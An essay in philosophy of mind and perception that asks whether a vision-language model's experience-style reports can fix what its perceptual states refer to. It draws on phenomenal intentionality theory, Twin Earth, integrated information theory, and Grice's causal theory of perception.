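# Whether an AI system's reports about its perceptual states can fix what those states refer to

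## What it means for a report to fix reference

Reference is the relation between a word or mental state and the particular thing it is about. Philosophers disagree over what establishes that relation. In perception, much of the disagreement is over whether a person's conscious experience of how a scene looks is enough to determine which things her visual state is about, or whether causes and surroundings also help determine this. A similar question arises for AI systems that take in images and answer in words. Their answers use the words people use for experience, and it is unclear whether those answers, or any experience behind them, can determine what the system's internal states refer to.

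If a user asks a model connected to a camera pointed at a desk what is there, the model might output, "I see a red mug, and it looks bright to me." It could output that exact sentence in five situations.

1. The original mug: a red mug stands on the desk in front of the camera.
2. The swapped mug: overnight, someone has replaced it with another mug that looks exactly the same.
3. The recording: the desk is empty, and someone feeds the model a stored image of the original mug in place of the live picture.
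4. The missing image: the camera has come unplugged, and no picture reaches the model at all.
5. The planted state: no mug is in view, and an experimenter adds the activation pattern for "mug" directly to the network's internal processing (researchers call this concept injection).

A phenomenal-style report is a statement in the language people use for experience. The label describes only the wording and leaves open whether any experience lies behind it. A perceptual state is an internal state that a system enters because it has processed sensory input, or as if it had. Phenomenal character is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, if it is like anything.

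Content is how a state represents things as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are whatever is inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Most philosophers of perception now use the newspaper sense, and they often spell it out as accuracy conditions, the conditions under which the state would be accurate. In one of the entry's examples, a person sees a red fish without realizing that she is looking into a mirror. Her experience is inaccurate because it represents a fish in front of her when the fish is actually behind her, but she still sees that fish. A state can be about a particular thing and represent it inaccurately, so content and reference need separate names.

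Philosophers also classify experiences by their relation to the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Perception* (2005) gives the usual definitions. In a veridical experience, the subject perceives an ordinary object and it appears as it really is. In an illusion, she perceives an ordinary object but it appears different from how it really is, as when peculiar lighting makes a white wall look yellow. In a hallucination, she perceives no ordinary object, but things seem to her exactly as they would in a veridical perception.

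These categories also apply to the model's perceptual states, whether or not those states are experiences. The original mug produces a veridical state, and so does the swapped mug, because there is a red mug on the desk in both cases. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two. A white mug under a red lamp would produce an illusion. The missing image and the planted state look more like hallucination, and the recording probably does too, although someone could reply that a recording lets a viewer see the original mug indirectly. Engineers use "hallucination" more loosely, for output with invented detail. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, includes invented attributes and actions as well as invented objects. A model that adds a chip to an intact handle is therefore hallucinating in the engineer's sense, while a philosopher would consider the case closer to illusion.

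### From pixels to a sentence

Vision-language models turn images into vectors (lists of numbers), process them together with text, and answer in words. Most have a visual encoder, a language model, and a connection between them. A typical encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. It puts each square's color values into a list, multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the square's position. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, then updates each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of red glaze on a mug also reflects the handle beside it and the desk underneath.

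The connecting part converts these results into a form the language model can use. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, it is a small two-layer network. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), this network compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one vector, called a visual token, the same size as the language model's own vectors. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels in some open models. At that rate, a 640-by-480 picture becomes 300 visual tokens, and a mug that fills a 96-by-96 square of the picture takes up about nine of them.

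The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Vo gives the formula:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v)

Here v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the picture and the text so far, and one of those tokens is added to the text. "Mug" follows "I see a red" because training made that continuation probable for visual tokens like these. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained only the connecting part, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. They then trained all the parts together, on about a trillion tokens in the next stage alone. An earlier Qwen model had rewritten captions to make them fuller, so the connection between real mugs and the word "mug" depends partly on another AI system.

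Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate vision encoders for most of the Gemma 4 family but none for the 12-billion-parameter version, which feeds pixels straight to the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) examines that model and another of the same type and finds that their early layers do an encoder's job. A perceptual state can therefore be in any component, as long as it carries the picture's information toward the answer.

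Suppose the recording is the same frame the camera captured while the original mug stood there. Every pixel matches, so if the model is asked the same question, every visual token and every probability will match too. The swapped mug is nearly the same case, though in practice two photographs never match pixel for pixel. Any difference in reference between these cases has to come from outside that run of the network, either from what is in front of the lens or from how the model got its weights.

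In the other two situations, the same sentence can come from quite different internal conditions. With no picture, v drops out of the formula, but the formula still yields a next token, and "mug" is a likely word when the subject is desks. With a planted state, the experimenter has changed the network's values partway through the calculation.

### Two senses of "fix"

A report might fix reference in two senses. It might help make it the case that the model's state refers to a certain mug, or it might only give an observer evidence of what the state refers to, whatever makes it so.

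Evidence of what an internal state refers to is easier to get than a report that fixes it. If long testing showed that a model outputs "I see a red mug" almost only when a red mug is in view, the sentence would be a useful sign of what the state responds to. But this kind of evidence faces a well-known problem from philosophy, which Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem and Landau and Keren (2026) bring to machine learning in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog. If a state simply represents whatever causes it, then this one represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and it was never mistaken about the horse. The light reaching the eye and the pattern on the retina also cause the state, and a purely causal account has trouble explaining why the state represents the dog instead. The model's state might likewise represent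 mugs, mug-shaped patches of pixels, or mugs together with red bowls at dusk, and the model would output the same sentence in each case.

Landau and Keren argue that similar internal geometry in two models does not determine what either model represents. They are responding to the claim that large models' geometries grow more alike because the models converge on a single underlying reality. The geometries may also be less similar than they look. They cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues showing that bigger models leave more room for chance correlations, and that many published similarities vanished after controlling for this. The same caution applies to matching reports from two systems, or from one system on two days.

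On some theories, a report could also be part of what makes a state refer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of whether a vector's content depends on its relation to inputs from the environment, its relation to behavior, or something else, and a report is a piece of behavior. On theories where what a state refers to depends on how the rest of the system uses it, producing the word "mug" would be one of those uses, along with others such as guiding a robot arm to the handle. Reference would depend mostly on an established pattern of use, so a single report would add very little.

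Engineers use "reference" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion here. In Vo's textbook, a "referring expression" is a phrase such as "the small red cup on the left", and the model's task is to find the image region that fits it. A model can do this perfectly with the recording, because the region exists even though the desk is empty. A high score shows that the model found the right part of the picture, but not which mug, if any, its state is about.

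### The mug and the state

A report can be about the mug or about the system's own state. "I see a red mug" is at least partly a claim about what is on the desk, while "It looks bright to me" seems to be a claim about the speaker. One kind of claim can be true when the other is false. If a mug-related state is planted in the network with no mug in view, the report "I see a mug" would be false, but a report that something mug-related is active inside the network would be true. A model could be good at one kind of report and bad at the other.

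It is not always clear whether a report that uses "looks" is about an experience or its object. Some philosophers hold that experience is transparent, meaning that people who try to attend to an experience find only the objects it presents. If they are right, "It looks bright" is still about the mug. The usual reply is that an experience can change without its object seeming to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a viewer who takes off her glasses while looking at a snow-covered churchyard. The scene goes blurry, but the churchyard does not seem to have changed.

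J. M. Hinton offered a more deflationary reading of statements about how things appear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009), he took such a statement to be equivalent to saying that the speaker is either perceiving the thing in question or having an illusion or hallucination of it. On this view, the statement does not report an inner event that the cases share. If that is right, "it looks bright to me" is a poor way to identify the state behind it, even when a person says it sincerely.

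### The argument in three steps

Someone who takes the model's sentence to settle what its state is about needs something like the following argument.

1. If two perceptual states give rise to the same phenomenal-style report, they have the same phenomenal character.
2. If they have the same phenomenal character, they have the same content.
3. If they have the same content, they refer to the same thing.

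It follows that states behind the same report refer to the same thing. In the swapped mug case, the reports match, but on the ordinary understanding the state was about one mug on Monday and a different mug on Tuesday. Since the argument is valid, anyone who accepts the ordinary understanding has to reject one of the argument's premises.

Positions differ over whether to reject the step from a report to the phenomenal character of an experience or the step from that character to the experience's content. Many naive realists, who hold that the objects a person perceives are literally constituents of her experience, reject the first step because they think a hallucination can be indistinguishable from a perception and still differ from it in character. Experiments on AI self-reports test a different weakness in that step, which is whether a report depends on the state it describes. Phenomenal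 intentionality theory, the view that phenomenal character is the basic source of content, accepts the second step. Philosophers who think that experiences with the same character can present different objects reject or weaken it. For example, *perceptual content* (2018) summarizes Susanna Schellenberg's view that such experiences share a type of content, while the particular content depends on the object perceived. Those who think that experiences with the same character can present different properties also reject the second step.

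Even proponents of phenomenal intentionality disagree about the step from content to reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), Brian Loar held that experience by itself only purports to refer and needs outside relations to secure a referent, whereas Katalin Farkas thinks a theory of intentionality can do without this externally determined addition. Externalists, who hold that what a state is about depends partly on things outside the subject, reject either this step or the one before it, depending on whether they treat the outside factors as part of content.

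The choice between notions of content determines where the inference from same character to same reference fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contents that include the object perceived from contents that include only the properties it appears to have. If contents include only properties, the content is roughly that there is a red mug at a certain spot. This stays the same when one mug is swapped for another that looks identical, so it is plausible that experiences with the same character have the same content. But one mug meets the condition on Monday and another on Tuesday, so the same content doesn't guarantee the same reference. If contents include the object, the content consists of this particular mug and the property of being a red mug. The same content then trivially guarantees the same reference, but the swap changes the content while everything looks the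 same, so the same character doesn't guarantee the same content.

Neither reading allows both steps. A defender could deny that the state's reference changed overnight, or insist that a swap nobody can detect changes what the experience is like. The second reply gives up the step from report to character, and neither reply looks attractive.

Even a sound version of the argument would show only that a system's reports match what its perceptual states refer to. The reports would then be evidence of what the states refer to, but the argument would leave open whether they help make the states refer.

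The steps can be examined without assuming that any AI system has experiences, because each is a conditional. Philosophers have worked out the steps from character to content and from content to reference mainly on human cases, where the experience is not in doubt. For the model, the steps can also be stated neutrally, by replacing "phenomenal character" with "internal state". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) applies that term to both brains and artificial networks, without deciding in advance whether the state represents anything. Even in the neutral version, the first step has a problem, because the model can produce the sentence from different internal states in the missing-image and planted-state cases.

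Content does not obviously require experience. Unconscious stages of human visual processing would have content in the accuracy-condition sense if there are conditions under which they are accurate. Content does require room for error, and carrying information is not enough to provide it. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. Her visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, yet she reaches left for things on her right. Information alone gives no basis for saying that her visual system misrepresents where those things are.

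If the model has no experiences at all, the original argument does not apply, because the model's states have no phenomenal character to share. Concluding that those states refer to nothing would require a further premise, that all aboutness derives at least partly from experience, and many externalists deny it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's view that a system can refer to the dominant causal source of information in its training without having any mental attitudes.

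## The view that experience itself settles content

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality theory hold that when a red mug looks a certain way to a person, her experience represents a red mug simply because of what the experience is like. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for a mental state's being about something. In recent decades, many of them treated intentionality and consciousness as separate subjects, regarding pain as a feeling that isn't about anything and belief as a state with intentionality but no feeling. Defenders of the theory reject this separation.

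If the view's defenders are right, the character of an experience settles at least one kind of content, though several of the best-known defenders don't think it also settles reference.

### Three versions of the theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three claims, which differ in how much of the mind they cover:

- Weak version: some states have content purely because of their phenomenal character.
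- Moderate version: every state with content either has it purely because of its phenomenal character or gets it at least partly from states that do.
- Strong version: every state with content has it purely because of its phenomenal character.

Many philosophers accept the weak version, including those who think that experience is itself a kind of representation. The strong version is rare. Its main difficulty is beliefs that a person holds without thinking about them. Five minutes ago you probably believed that monkeys like bananas, but there was nothing it was like to believe it. Some defenders reply that such a belief is only a disposition to have contentful states and has no content of its own. Pitt (2009) defends the underlying thesis that the content of mental states is phenomenological.

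Most self-described phenomenal intentionality theorists hold at least the moderate version. They have to explain how a state with no phenomenal character could get its content from states that have it. John Searle holds that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have a conscious thought, and takes its content from that thought. Others appeal to the belief's functional connections with conscious states. Uriah Kriegel holds that the belief has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, where the interpreter is a perfectly rational being whose interpretations are conscious.

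### Phenomenal duplicates

Horgan and Tienson (2002) begin with a description of ordinary experience. When you see a red pen on a table, the redness appears to be on the surface of the pen rather than a feature of your own mind, and the pen appears at a certain place in a room. They conclude that sensory experience has content that is inseparable from its phenomenal character.

They then ask the reader to imagine a phenomenal duplicate, a creature whose experience matches yours exactly throughout its existence. Nothing else about the creature is given. It might live in a house like yours, or it might be a disembodied mind that has hallucinated everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in four steps:

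1. Phenomenal duplicates necessarily share many perceptual contents.
2. So they have the same perceptual beliefs.
3. So they share many of their other beliefs.
4. So they share a great deal of content in perception, in perceptual belief and in the rest of their beliefs.

An example supports the opening step. You and your duplicate each have an experience of a picture hanging crooked. Your experience may be accurate while your duplicate's is not, depending on what is in front of each of you. But both experiences require the same thing to be accurate, a picture that is there and is crooked. You might both seem to check with a level, or seem to discover that the picture is a hologram, and the same discoveries would count against both experiences.

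Horgan and Tienson move from perception to belief by pointing out that people normally accept what they seem to see, and that there is something it is like to accept it. Your duplicate has this feeling of acceptance too, connected to its other experiences just as yours is to your own. They think it is intuitively clear that such a state is a belief. They apply the same reasoning to wondering whether to cook meatloaf and thinking that there is beer in the fridge.

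Critics have mostly attacked the link between character and content. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that the conclusion requires phenomenal and intentional states to vary together in a certain way, and that nobody has established that they do. They see inadequate reason to think that phenomenal character determines even perceptual beliefs. Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, describes thinking that George Bush was president while images and sounds from a speech ran through his mind. When he had the same thought again after a break, he noticed nothing distinctive. If he was right, thoughts with the same content can differ in character. This contradicts the claim that each content has its own special feel, but the theory doesn't need that claim. It requires only that each character go with no more than one content.

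Another criticism, which matters more for reference, is that Horgan and Tienson leave it unclear which kind of content phenomenal character is supposed to determine (*Phenomenology and Perceptual Content*, 2019). Horgan and Tienson acknowledge that the two crooked-picture experiences have different accuracy conditions in one sense, because you and your duplicate are looking at different pictures. The experiences share the general condition that there be a crooked picture, but that condition doesn't specify which picture it is.

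Charles Siewert gives a shorter argument that doesn't rely on duplicates. Suppose it looks to you as if there is something X-shaped in a certain position. Being in that phenomenal state is enough to make things look that way to you, and you are accurate or inaccurate depending on whether they are that way. So the state by itself makes you assessable for accuracy, and a state that does this has content.

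A drawing of an X is different, since it is accurate or inaccurate only if someone takes it to depict something. An opponent could say that experience also needs an interpretation, which always accompanies it and supplies its accuracy conditions. Siewert argues at length against the possible sources of such an interpretation. Brie Gertler raised a different objection, that content might give rise to phenomenal character instead of the other way around. The two would then occur together even though experience wasn't the source of the content.

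If Siewert's argument works, any X-shaped thing in the right place would make your experience accurate. So the argument gives no reason to think that experience alone makes your perceptual state refer to the original mug rather than its replacement.

### The brain in a vat

In one thought experiment, a woman is lying on a beach with a frappé and believes that she is. An exact physical duplicate of her brain floats in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the same stimulation as hers. Intuitively, the duplicate believes the same thing about itself, and its belief is false. If their mental lives match in this way, the content they share can't depend on contact with beaches, because the duplicate has never had any.

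Narrow content depends only on what is inside the subject, while wide content also depends on the subject's surroundings or history. The brain-in-a-vat case is supposed to show that a great deal of content is narrow, and defenders of phenomenal intentionality argue that phenomenal character best explains where narrow content comes from.

Horgan and Tienson support this by pointing out that a beach can change what the woman's experience is like only by affecting her sense organs, which can do so only by sending signals to her brain. They argue that the same signals would give her the same experience, whatever had produced them. A naive realist will not accept this, because the fact that outside objects act on experience through the nerves doesn't by itself show that they can't also be constituents of it.

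In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar finds that he can imagine being an isolated brain whose states represent things to it just as his own states do to him. He grants that this doesn't prove that internal content exists, and he aims to show that the idea makes sense. Wilson objects that intuitions about brains in vats are products of theory, and that many opponents won't share them. This objection seems fair against anyone who treats the thought experiment as independent evidence, but it is weaker against Loar's more modest project.

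The case also differs from that of an AI system because the brain is a physical copy of one that we already know to be conscious, so it is natural to assume that it has experiences. We have no such basis for assuming that a neural network has experiences when an experimenter plants a mug-related state in it.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Defenders of the theory also argue that its rivals can't explain what settles content. Woodward holds that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. A more detailed version of this objection concerns determinacy, meaning whether there is a fact about exactly what a state represents.

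The standard example comes from W. V. Quine. Whenever there is a rabbit, there is also a collection of undetached rabbit parts, in the same place and with the same effects on anyone nearby. A Martian who knew every physical fact about Earth apparently could not tell whether people's thoughts were about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Saul Kripke described a similar problem for arithmetic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" for numbers below 57 and 5 otherwise. Someone who had only added numbers below 57 would have behaved the same way whichever one she meant.

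Yet it seems obvious that people think about rabbits and mean addition by "plus". Horgan and Tienson say this is because thinking that rabbits have tails is a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. If phenomenal character determines content, the two experiences have different contents, and the indeterminacy disappears.

The argument works only if thoughts have a phenomenal character of their own, beyond that of any images or inner speech that come with them. Sensory character isn't enough, because a rabbit and its undetached parts look exactly alike. One piece of evidence is that the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" seems to feel different depending on whether the listener takes it to be about going to see relatives or about relatives who have come to stay, even though the sounds are the same. Horgan and Tienson also mention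 reaching for a tool in a cabinet while talking about something else. The thought that the tool is there doesn't seem to come in words. Skeptics reply that subtle differences in imagery or emotion could explain these cases, and they report finding less than the defenders do when they introspect. Introspection alone seems unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

The argument also conflicts with the view that the mind is physical. It assumes that content is determinate and that all the physical facts together do not make it so. If experience makes it determinate, then experience must involve something beyond the physical facts. Adam Pautz, himself a defender of phenomenal intentionality, objects to the argument for related reasons. Anyone with good grounds for thinking that the mind is physical has to reject one of the assumptions, and may decide that content is less determinate than it seems.

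For perception, the rabbit problem resembles the earlier one about whether a state represents dogs or dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. Phenomenal intentionality theory offers a solution only if experiencing something as one candidate feels different from experiencing it as the other. Seeing something as a whole mug plausibly feels different from seeing it as a patch of color, but it is much less plausible that it feels different from seeing it as a collection of undetached mug parts.

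### Twin Earth

The main objection to the theory is that phenomenal duplicates can apparently think about different things. Alice lives on Earth, and Twin Alice lives on a distant copy of Earth. Their experiences have matched all their lives, and each has a brother called Bob. When either of them thinks "Bob is happy," the truth of her thought depends only on whether her own brother is happy.

The swapped mug is a small version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, with two days in place of two planets. The liquid in Twin Earth's rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, called XYZ. When people there say "water," they refer to XYZ, while people on Earth refer to H₂O. The match between the planets isn't quite perfect, as Horgan and Tienson note, since some people on Earth think that water is H₂O and their twins think that it is XYZ.

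The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three replies. The most uncompromising is to deny that there is any wide content. Katalin Farkas holds that the two Alices' thoughts share a single, narrow content, and that context explains why different brothers make them true. On a simple version, the content works like a rule. Given a context and a possible situation, the thought is true if the person who bears the name "Bob" in that context is happy in that situation. Similarly, two people who say "I am tired" follow the same rule for using "I," but each is talking about herself. David Pitt also rejects wide content and tries to explain away the intuitions behind it. This reply keeps the principle that character settles content, but because the two Alices' thoughts have the same content, content doesn't settle which Bob each thought is about.

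Loar, Horgan and Tienson, and David Chalmers instead accept both narrow and wide content, and derive wide content from narrow content plus the surroundings. In Horgan and Tienson's example, Alfred and Bertrand are looking at different barns, and each says, "That's an old barn." Their statements have the same narrow truth conditions, since each requires that the speaker be facing a real barn, not a stage set, and that the barn be old. The wide truth conditions differ because they depend on the age of the particular barn each man is looking at.

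They explain the connection through what they call grounding presuppositions. Experience determines what would count as a suitable referent, but whether there is one, and who it is, depends on the world. For example, your thoughts about Bill Clinton presuppose that there is a person of that name with certain features. Your thoughts refer to someone in your surroundings if he satisfies this presupposition and you stand in the right relations to him. Your counterpart on Twin Earth has matching thoughts that refer to a different man. A disembodied duplicate of you that has hallucinated its whole life also has thoughts that seem to it to be about Clinton, but they refer to nobody.

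The relations matter more to what a thought is about than the word "presupposition" might suggest. The Clinton on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could both fit everything you would say about Clinton, but your thoughts are about the one on Earth because he is the one you have heard about and seen on television.

The remaining reply is that an experience itself depends partly on which particular object is perceived. John Campbell holds that perceptual experience is wide in this sense, and some recent writers have combined phenomenal intentionality with naive realism. On such a view, seeing the original mug and seeing its replacement could be different experiences. Experience would then help settle reference, but matching reports would no longer guarantee matching experiences. Few defenders of phenomenal intentionality have adopted this view.

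### Purporting to refer

Loar gives the most careful account of what role experience still has if the world settles reference. He describes externalists as arguing that mental states have content only if they refer to something, at least to properties, and that reference to outside things and properties depends on causal and social relations. An isolated brain lacks those relations to what its twin refers to, so, they conclude, it can't share the content of its twin's thoughts about the world. Loar accepts that reference depends on these relations but denies that content requires reference.

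In Loar's main example, someone shows you a series of lemons that look exactly alike, and you think "that's yellow" about each of them. Afterwards you learn that some of the lemons were hallucinations, produced through wires attached to your head. All the thoughts seem to present their objects in the same visual way. A relation to a lemon can't explain what they have in common, since in some cases there was no lemon. Loar says that all the thoughts purport to refer, meaning that they are directed as if at an object, and that you can notice this directedness in the experience itself.

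An externalist will answer that even the hallucinated lemon looked yellow and round, and that to represent something as round you must at least refer to roundness. Some internalists would say that certain concepts refer without depending on the outside world. The concept "and" seems to work like this, because playing the right role in reasoning is enough to make a concept stand for conjunction. Loar doesn't think that spatial concepts can work this way. They seem to rely partly on pointing, in sight or touch, to "a relation of that general sort," and what a person points to visually depends on what she is actually seeing.

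Loar extends the idea of purporting to refer from objects to properties. Someone can recognize a type of elm by sight without knowing its name. She can wonder whether there are trees of that kind in Philadelphia, and her thought is directed at a kind even if she has never actually singled out a kind. Loar thinks the same is true of basic concepts of shape and position. His twin, a brain in a vat, shares all this directedness, but its concepts don't refer to physical objects or spatial relations. He can therefore agree with much of Putnam's argument that such a brain's words couldn't refer to the things ours do.

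Loar concedes that experience doesn't settle which lemon a thought refers to, or even that the concept "round" refers to roundness. But he holds that experience does affect which relations to the outside world matter. When a person picks something out by sight, the referent of her thought depends on the optical and causal connection between her and an object. When she uses a name she has learned from others and intends to follow their usage, its referent depends on what they use it to refer to. In both cases, the way she thinks determines which relation matters, and facts outside her then determine what the referent is.

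The account is weakest on directedness. Loar mostly explains it by asking readers to notice it in their own experience, and he sets aside how anything in a brain could produce it. Horgan and Tienson similarly say it is very hard to explain why a physical state should be directed at anything in the precise way that experience is. If the theory is right, it identifies the source of content, but it doesn't explain how experience provides that content, and its defenders criticize causal theories for leaving a similar gap.

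### Meaning in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, leads to an especially strong separation between meaning and reference. According to the theory, a system is conscious if its parts form a whole whose causal power over itself can't be reduced to that of the parts. The details of this causal structure are supposed to fully explain what the system's experience is like. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024) add in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* that "the meaning is the feeling," that is, the same structure is also what the experience means to the system.

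They illustrate this with two simulated networks of 13 on-off units. In each network, eight units copy a row of eight inputs, four detectors each respond to certain patterns among five neighboring units, and a single top unit turns on when any detector does. One network's detectors respond to segments, meaning two or three lit units in a row with unlit units on either side. The other network's detectors respond to a single lit unit or to three in a row.

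When Mayner and colleagues showed both networks three lit units in a row, the same units came on in each. The researchers still calculated different causal structures for the two networks, because their detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. If the theory is right, the input meant "segment" in one network and something else in the other, a difference that a record of active units alone would not show.

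They then placed the segment-detecting network in three environments. In the first, a process regularly produced three lit units in a row. In the second, processes produced only pairs, which sometimes overlapped to look like a group of three. The third was pure noise, in which three in a row occasionally came up by chance. When the same pattern appeared, the network entered the same state in all three environments, and its calculated structure was the same, so by the theory it had the same meaning each time. But Mayner and colleagues say the meaning had a referent only in the first environment, where a process produced groups of three.

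The simulation makes the view precise but doesn't test it. The structure is calculated from the network's connections, current state and current input, so it follows from the method that the structure is the same in all three environments. The simulation also can't show that the structure is an experience or a meaning, since those claims come from the theory. Someone could also dispute the account of reference. Three input units were lit in all three environments, so perhaps the network's state successfully referred to them each time. Mayner and colleagues reach a different result because they look for a referent among the processes that generate the inputs.

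They also define a measure of how far an input caused an internal state, called the triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the internal state given the input, and q is its average probability over all possible inputs. The coefficient is 1 if the input guarantees the state and 0 if it does not make the state more likely. In one example, the top unit had a coefficient of 0.83, with about an 87 percent chance of activating given that input and a 44 percent chance on average. In a conscious system, a low coefficient would indicate that part of an experience was imagined or hallucinated.

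This measure could help distinguish seeing a mug from dreaming of one, but not a live view from a perfect recording, because it doesn't cover anything beyond the sensors.

Mayner and colleagues accept that a well-adapted animal's experiences will often correspond to real causes, because evolution and learning shape brains to respond to important features of their surroundings. In their view, this correspondence explains how the animal came to have the meanings it does, but it isn't part of what those meanings are.

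### What follows for AI reports

A defender of phenomenal intentionality would first ask whether a vision-language model has experiences. If it did, and one of its states had the same phenomenal character as a person's experience of a red mug, that character, rather than the model's report "I see a red mug," would make the state represent a red mug. Horgan and Tienson distinguish what an experience is like from the judgments a subject makes about it, and they accept that those judgments can be wrong. They also allow that some animals might have contentful experiences without being able to make any judgments about them. So a state could have content that its subject misreports or does not report at all.

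If the model has no experiences, its use of the same words as a conscious person settles nothing about what its states represent. On the moderate version of the theory, its words and states might still derive content from conscious minds. Readers give meaning to the words on a printed page, and Kriegel's ideal interpreter might ascribe content to a model's internal states. But the model's own report would not be the source of that content.

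The theory leaves open which systems have experiences. Mayner and colleagues think that computers are poorly suited to having them, because their internal organization is modular and typically runs in one direction. They expect that computers may soon behave much as people do even though nothing means anything to them. Other theories of consciousness could lead to a different answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that phenomenal consciousness might consist in tracking things in the environment. In that case, a system with the right connections to the world might have both experience and content.

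Krzanowski argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that even a conscious model might not mean anything by its words, using a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs. A defender of phenomenal intentionality could agree about the hieroglyphs, because a person who copies signs she can't read has experiences of lines and shapes, and these represent lines and shapes, not whatever the signs mean. A language model could likewise have experiences of some kind and produce the word "mug" without having had an experience of a mug.

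## Experiences that match but present different objects

The case for separating content from character usually begins with experiences that a person can't tell apart. *Perceptual Particularity* (Schellenberg, 2016) describes a woman called Kim who has three such experiences in a row. Kim sees a cup. Someone then swaps it for another cup that looks exactly the same, and she sees that one. Finally, she hallucinates a cup. It seems to Kim that she has been looking at one cup all along.

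Her experiences of the two real cups give rise to an argument that character doesn't settle content:

1. The two experiences have the same phenomenal character.
2. The earlier experience is accurate only if the original cup is the way it looks to Kim, and the later one is accurate only if the replacement is.
3. The conditions under which an experience is accurate make up its content.
4. So the two experiences have different contents, even though they have the same character.

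The argument also applies to the hallucination. If the content of each perception includes the cup Kim sees, the hallucination can't share that content, because she isn't seeing any cup when she hallucinates.

Kim's failure to notice the change doesn't by itself show that her experiences have the same character. People often miss differences because they aren't paying attention or their eyesight isn't good enough. Schellenberg (2019), in *Fregean Particularism*, sets a higher standard, on which if two experiences have the same character, the subject couldn't find a difference between them even with ideal powers of perception and introspection. Experiences of two cups that look exactly alike seem to meet this standard, since better eyesight wouldn't reveal a difference.

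The claim about accuracy is more controversial. Schellenberg (2010), in *The particularity and phenomenology of perceptual experience*, defends it by taking the content of such an experience to be something like "that coffee cup is white." On this view, "that" has to refer to the cup the subject is looking at, so having some white cup in the right place isn't enough. Martin Davies agrees that experiences of indistinguishable objects have the same character, but he thinks that content is a matter of how the world seems to the subject. He concludes that the experiences have the same content, so neither cup can be part of it. To decide between these positions, philosophers have looked for cases in which the scene fits a person's experience but she isn't seeing the thing that fits.

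### Grice's clock

The best-known case comes from *The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice 1961), where Grice asks whether a person can see an object that plays no part in causing her experience. Suppose it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one. But an expert is stimulating his cortex, or has given him something like a post-hypnotic suggestion, and could make things look that way even if the shelf were empty. Someone then moves the clock or takes it away, and things look the same to him. Grice thinks we would say that the man never saw the clock, although it was right in front of his eyes. Philosophers call such an experience a veridical hallucination.

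Grice also gives a more ordinary example, in which a mirror stands between you and a pillar and reflects a similar pillar somewhere else. You see the reflected pillar and not the hidden one, even though the hidden one is exactly where a pillar seems to be. The natural explanation is that only the reflected pillar affects how things look to you.

Causing an experience isn't enough to make something its object, since the sun and the viewer's eyes also help cause it. H. H. Price had suggested that changes in the sun or the eyes would affect all of a person's visual impressions, while changes in an object she sees would affect only some of them. Grice replies by imagining a dark night on which a separate torch lights each of several objects. Tampering with one torch changes how only one object looks, but a person can see the objects without seeing the torches. Grice instead proposes pointing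 to clear examples, such as the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand there, and letting specialists work out what kind of causal process the examples have in common. McGinn, in *Causality and Perception*, finds the causal requirement very plausible but suspects that it needs amending, partly because it is unclear whether a clock itself or only its surface causes the impression of a clock.

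Grice holds that the man doesn't see the clock. His experience may still be accurate, because there is a clock on the shelf, just as there seems to be. Some philosophers have used such cases to support the view that content is general. *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought* (Martin 2002) illustrates their reasoning with a person who hallucinates an orange on a table. If someone then puts a suitable orange there, the experience matches the scene, but the person still can't see the orange. So one kind of accuracy requires only some orange or other.

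### Misperceiving one thing while another fits

Matthew Soteriou and Michael Tye adapted Grice's cases so that the subject sees something but misperceives it. *Vehicle-representationalism and hallucination* (de Sá Pereira, 2019) presents Tye's version, in which you seem to see a yellow cube straight ahead. You are actually looking into an angled mirror that reflects a white cube off to your right, and unusual lighting makes that cube look yellow. Behind the mirror, a yellow cube happens to sit exactly where the cube seems to be. The scene is just as your experience presents it, but you are wrong about both the color and the position of the only cube you see.

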